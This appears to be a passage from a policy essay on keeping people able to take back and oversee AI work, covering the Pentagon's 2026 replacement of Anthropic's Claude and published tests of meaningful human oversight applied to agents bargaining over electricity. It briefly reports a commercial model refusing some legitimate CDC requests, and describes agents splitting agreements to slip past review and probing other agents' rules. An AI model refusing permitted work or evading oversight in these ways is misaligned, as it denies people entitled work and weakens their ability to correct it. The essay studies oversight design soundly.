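Electricity offers a more encouraging case. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening switches at substations. Crews drove out, closed the switches by hand and restored service within about six hours. They succeeded because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

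### Dependence on suppliers

The Pentagon had to replace an important AI supplier in 2026 after a dispute over who should set limits on the military's use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

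The Pentagon argued that the law and the elected government should set the limits on military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception.

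Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. The company believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

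The two sides were partly answering different questions. An elected government has the better claim to decide which uses of force are legitimate, because voters can remove it, but a manufacturer usually knows more about whether its product is fit for a particular use. A company that refuses to sell for some purpose doesn't normally control its customer, who can buy elsewhere. If the customer has no alternative, though, the refusal comes close to a veto. Congress could settle some of these questions by passing legal limits that would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.

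On 27 February, with no agreement reached, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. American officers were still using Claude when the attack on Iran began the next day.

A memo of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven, the targeting platform, had switched months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the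 Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to describe the change as smooth. It still took more than six months, even though the Pentagon is a valuable customer and generals were soon calling small start-ups (Stone 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). A town council trying to replace its AI supplier would attract much less interest.

Several civil agencies cut off Claude within days of Trump's order, which suggests that little depended on it yet. But the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after the order.

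Courts have disagreed about the dispute. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban, but noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse predicted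 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

A supplier's power also depends on how it delivers the model. Lin's order records as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, though a model may still refuse a task because of its training. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 that version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A civilian agency that buys an ordinary commercial service may therefore be more exposed to its supplier's rules than an army is.

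The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with AI from other companies, so its experience doesn't show that people could take over the work. Without software like Maven, the army would have to go back to targeting cells of about 2,000 people or accept a much slower campaign.

### Dependence on one another

An institution with skilled staff and a cooperative supplier may still be unable to take the work back if its partners' systems are built to receive replies from a machine. In the power shortage, the six bodies make 4,000 agreements an hour, each between two bodies, so each body takes part in about 1,300 on average. If the hospital trust withdrew its agent and its staff spent three minutes on each agreement, it would need about 65 people negotiating at once. The other bodies would also need people to answer the trust's calls.

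Before the agents arrived, officials probably agreed on one plan for the evening and changed it a few times. A human fallback is feasible if it is that simple, so the trust shouldn't try to copy the agents' work by hand. All six bodies have to adopt the fallback together.

American hospitals faced this problem in February 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims between hospitals and insurers. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but many hospitals could not send bills or receive payment. Switching to a competitor meant setting up new connections with insurers, which many found difficult. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, told its contractors to accept paper claims, which helped hospitals only because the contractors would process them.

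Governments could require every public body to accept replies from people and give them reasonable time to respond. In the region, a rule might reserve part of the spare electricity supply for bodies that answer by phone. The agents would then reach fewer agreements, and some electricity might go unused, but a body could stop using agents without losing all the spare supply to those that still used them.

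### What it costs to keep a way back

Large institutions accept a second supplier more readily than any other remedy. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, and the Pentagon now uses several. Each added model requires another contract, and another round of tests because models have different strengths and faults. Using several suppliers helps less if they share a data centre or if one security update can crash them all. It also does not help an institution that wants people to do the work.

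To do that, the office needs staff who can work without the software. The main cost is their wages, since it doesn't need them on most days. It can recover some of this cost by having them decide a random tenth of ordinary cases by hand, which would keep them in practice and let the office compare their decisions with the software's. The Ukrainian crews and English doctors stayed in practice in a similar way, because their normal jobs used much of the necessary skill. In a long outage the staff could still handle only about a tenth of the usual work, so the office would need to decide beforehand which cases come first.

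Drills can show whether a fallback works in practice. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks and insurers to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to prepare exit plans for important technology suppliers. A drill slows work for a day, and one that goes wrong in a hospital or on a power grid can do harm. Organisers can also easily make a drill unrealistic, for example by warning everyone a month ahead or leaving out the partners whose systems need a reply. Nobody has established how often officials would need to practise, and the colonoscopy studies are too short to show this.

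Expiry dates put the burden on those who want to keep a system. If an agent's authority to bind its principal ends after a year, someone has to make the case for renewing it. Renewals take up legislators' time, and suppliers who can't count on a long contract charge higher prices. Legislatures have long used expiry dates, with mixed results. Since 1689, the British Parliament has had to renew the law on the armed forces regularly or let it lapse. It always renews the law because it could hardly leave the forces without a legal basis for discipline. The US Congress let some surveillance powers lapse in March 2020, but the National Security Agency had already shut down the phone-records programme for which those powers were best known.

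Legislators rarely let a power expire if they can't do without it, so an expiry date works best alongside a drill in working without that power. The region's legislature could have the agents' authority expire every October unless all six bodies had recently allocated electricity without the agents for one mild evening.

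## What makes a human role substantive

Even if all six bodies got through that mild evening without their agents, the agents would be running again the next day, with three duty officers watching them. Researchers, a parliamentary committee and a regulator have all proposed tests of whether people in that position have any real control. The tests set largely the same requirements for one person overseeing one system, but they are much less useful when several institutions produce a result together.

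### The published tests

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote one of the earliest tests of meaningful human control, for weapons. Their 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists three elements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. An operator's control therefore depends partly on designers, testers and trainers who are far from the battlefield.

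Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can really change the outcome. A broken stop button, or an objection that everyone ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it.
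- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull shift may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who can't change the result is therefore ineffective and can't fairly be blamed for it. She may not feel responsible either. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less informed than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

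The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also guard against unfairness, two aims that can conflict. A duty officer employed by a utility would face a similar conflict whenever helping a care home cost the utility money.

*TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), instead defines meaningful oversight partly by its results, as active involvement that improves decisions. An agency could measure whether its overseers' involvement does improve decisions. The EDPS also warns organisations against assuming that their overseers will have intentions suited to the role.

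A framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 computer science seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers watch for patterns and get the system redesigned or retrained, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. These overseers may work for different organisations. When the researchers applied the framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the job to the other. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact, and that such systems may need limits set before they start running.

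Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that the system hasn't simply shaped for them. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, has drafted more specific criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer must assess every decision about a person before it takes effect, and be able to influence the outcome. She must also have the authority to change the decision, understand the system through suitable training, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks don't count, and neither does having designed the system. The criteria were still a draft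 in August 2026, and the statutory code that will follow them isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. An override is of little use if reviewers lack the information or time to use it, or if their managers discourage them from using it. Contestability requires that the person a decision is about knows AI was involved, understands enough to challenge its role, and has somewhere effective to take the challenge.

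| | Horowitz and Scharre | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Joint Committee and ICO | Crick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer can change the outcome | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer has enough time | Implied | Treated as an influence on the conditions | Yes | Review must come before the effect | Yes |
| Overseer wants to do the job well | No | Yes | Yes | Independent judgement | Partly, through incentives |
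| People affected can challenge the decision | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several institutions produce the result | No | Several people can share responsibility, but not as a group | Overseers may be in different organisations | Supplier and user of a system | No separate test |

None of these tests settles who should control a result that several institutions produce together. The official in charge of one utility's agent can change that agent's orders, and she might know about a dozen of the forty agreements that cut off the care home, but she couldn't see or cancel the others. Officials at all six bodies could meet Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for their own agents without anyone meeting them for the care home's loss of power.

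Sterz and colleagues say that their definition leaves out group responsibility to keep things simple, and that it could be adapted to include it. A sensible adaptation would apply the four conditions to the combined result and name the person or body that meets them.

Military researchers Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on NATO research that describes human control along six dimensions, including time to decide and the ability to predict what the system will do. They recommend reassessing AI systems whenever they are combined, and monitoring the combination for behaviour that none of the parts showed alone.

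### Three officers and 4,000 agreements

Suppose an officer needs 90 seconds to review an agreement, so she can check 40 an hour. The region would need 100 reviewers on duty at all times to check 4,000 an hour. The three officers can check 120 an hour, or 3 per cent of the total.

Suppose also that 1 per cent of the agreements, or 40 an hour, are faulty, and that an officer recognises every faulty one she checks. The experiments with caseworkers suggest that a real officer would miss some.

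*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate, because nothing happens until she acts, and a person on the loop to a switch, because the system runs unless she intervenes. A compulsory signature is a gate even when signing becomes routine. A person on the loop can intervene in real time, after the event, or through limits set beforehand.

| Design | Faulty agreements caught per hour | What people still decide | Tests it passes |
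|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, with 100 reviewers | 40 | Every agreement | All the conditions on reviewers, for single agreements |
| Check a random 3 per cent | 1.2 | The sampled agreements, and whether the fault rate is acceptable | Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer; the ICO's only for the sample |
| Review the largest 3 per cent | 12, if one large agreement in ten is faulty | The largest agreements | Sterz and colleagues' and the ICO's, for those agreements |
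| Set limits and keep a stop | Only those that break a limit | The rules, and when to halt | Horowitz and Scharre's and Sterz and colleagues', for whoever sets the limits; not the ICO's |

The last column assumes that the officers have the training, information and authority they need. Crick's contestability also requires every design to give the care home's residents somewhere to complain, no matter who reviewed the agreements.

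Having people approve every agreement would take 300 reviewers a day, working eight-hour shifts without breaks. It would also slow the bargaining, since approving the forty agreements would take an hour if each depended on the one before. And the reviewers could still miss the harm to the care home. If a computer assigned each agreement at random to one of the 100 reviewers on duty, the forty would be spread across about 33 people, most of whom would see a single harmless agreement. With only three officers, the agents would have to slow to 120 agreements an hour for every agreement to be approved. That may be acceptable on a calm day, but the six bodies bought a faster system.

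A random sample catches few faults. The officers would expect to find 1.2 of the 40 faulty agreements each hour, and in about three hours out of ten they would find none. But the sample measures the fault rate well. After ten hours the officers would have checked 1,200 agreements and found about 12 faults. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, they would find about 36, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. People therefore keep some control over the running system but almost none over single acts. The sample wouldn't reveal the care home's problem, because on average it would contain about one of the forty agreements, and that one would look fine.

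Reviewing only the largest agreements makes better use of the officers' time if large agreements are more often faulty or do more harm. In the table's example, the officers catch ten times as many faults as they would with a random sample, but still miss 28. Agents could split one large agreement into three small ones because those go through faster, and so avoid review without intending to deceive anyone. The officers would again miss the care home.

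A threshold for each user's total loss would work better. Suppose the care home needs 100 kilowatts, each agreement cuts its supply by 2.5, and an officer gets an alert when any care home has lost 20. She would get the alert at the eighth agreement, while the home still had four-fifths of its supply.

The tests conflict over this kind of selection. Sterz and colleagues say that giving an overseer fewer cases can help, because she can learn more about each. But for hiring, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* requires people to consider every candidate, not just those with high scores. Both positions are reasonable, because Sterz and colleagues want to reduce the risk from a whole system, while the ICO wants to establish whether a person had any real part in one applicant's rejection. Selective review could make a system much safer overall even though no human considered the applicants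 below the threshold.

With limits and a stop, people decide most things before the shortage. Baum and Laux count this as control only if people can inspect the results and revise the limits afterwards. They regard a choice that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. The ICO wouldn't count designing the agents as involvement in their decisions either. But it treats a simple rule that a machine merely applies, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as a human decision. By that reasoning, "never cut off an operating theatre" would remain a person's decision even at machine speed, while the agents' bargaining over everyone else would not. (The ICO's rules cover decisions that use personal data, so they are only a yardstick for electricity.)

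Under this design, the officers don't check individual agreements or catch cases the limits don't cover. If an officer needs ten minutes to notice a problem and halt the agents, about 667 more agreements will take effect first, roughly seven of them faulty.

The region could combine these designs. The legislature could set limits on outcomes, two officers could handle alerts about users' total losses, and the third could check a random 40 agreements an hour. She would find a fault only about once every two and a half hours, but over a long shortage she could tell whether the limits were working. The arrangement would fail if the two officers got more than 80 alerts an hour, so exceeding that rate would be a good reason to slow the agents.

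### What war and civil administration could learn from each other

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) discusses lethal drones and cancer diagnosis together because in both, people work with software on decisions that affect lives. It describes a mistake called the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers make this mistake when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. The Patriot crews and the food-benefit caseworkers show that the trap exists in both military and civilian work, though what a person can do about it depends on the setting.

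Civil mistakes are usually easier to reverse than military ones, so civil bodies can rely more on later correction and less on prior approval. They could still follow the military practice of deciding in advance which acts need special authority, and require it for the few acts they can't reverse. Almost all of the region's 4,000 agreements could then go ahead without a person's approval, as long as officials had correctly identified the dangerous ones.

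A military enemy tries to deceive sensors, cut communications and exploit delay. Boardman and McNeish note that in such conditions, people may be able to exercise control only beforehand. A benefits office has no enemy trying to destroy it, which is a strong reason to reject military arguments for speed there. But it does face fraudsters and hackers, and agents bargaining for different principals will look for gaps in one another's rules. The Pentagon requires tests against an adaptive enemy. Similarly, the region could pay a team before winter to try to get harmful agreements past its thresholds. The team should also attack the officers' alerts, since Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight systems can become targets.

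**Appeal.** According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026), the ICO describes Britain's new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Nobody can challenge their place on a target list. Appeals also inform an institution about its mistakes, because the people harmed by a mistake are often the ones who know most about it. An army doesn't get that information before a strike. It could partly make up for this by having an officer argue against each planned target, using sources other than the record behind the recommendation. At Minab, that officer might have found the school's website. Her superiors would have to avoid judging her by how many targets were approved.

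**Secrecy.** Armies have a good reason to hide how they choose targets, because an enemy who knew the criteria would avoid meeting them. The care home's residents wouldn't gain much by gaming a priority list, so a legislature should publish it. Even so, the Joint Committee found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them. Parts of the civil state are closer to the military in their need for secrecy. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) doesn't cover police or intelligence work, which have separate provisions. Armed forces could borrow the civil practice of independent audit. Inspectors with security clearance could publish how long reviewers spent on targets and how often they refused one, without naming the targets.

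In a military chain of command, a commander can limit where, when and how several units use their systems, and answer for the combined result. Amoroso and colleagues would strengthen this by dividing responsibility clearly within the command structure, designing systems around the people who use them, and training those people to resist automation bias. They want a treaty to require all three measures, or military manuals to do so if states can't agree on a treaty. The six bodies have no common commander, but the region could make the official who can halt the agents also answer for their combined results.

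Civilian government should not copy the military's reliance on obedience. If the reports from Gaza are right, the pressure to approve targets quickly came down the chain of command, and the reviewers had nobody outside it to hear their objections. A duty officer could more safely refuse to rush a decision if a minister couldn't dismiss her for it.
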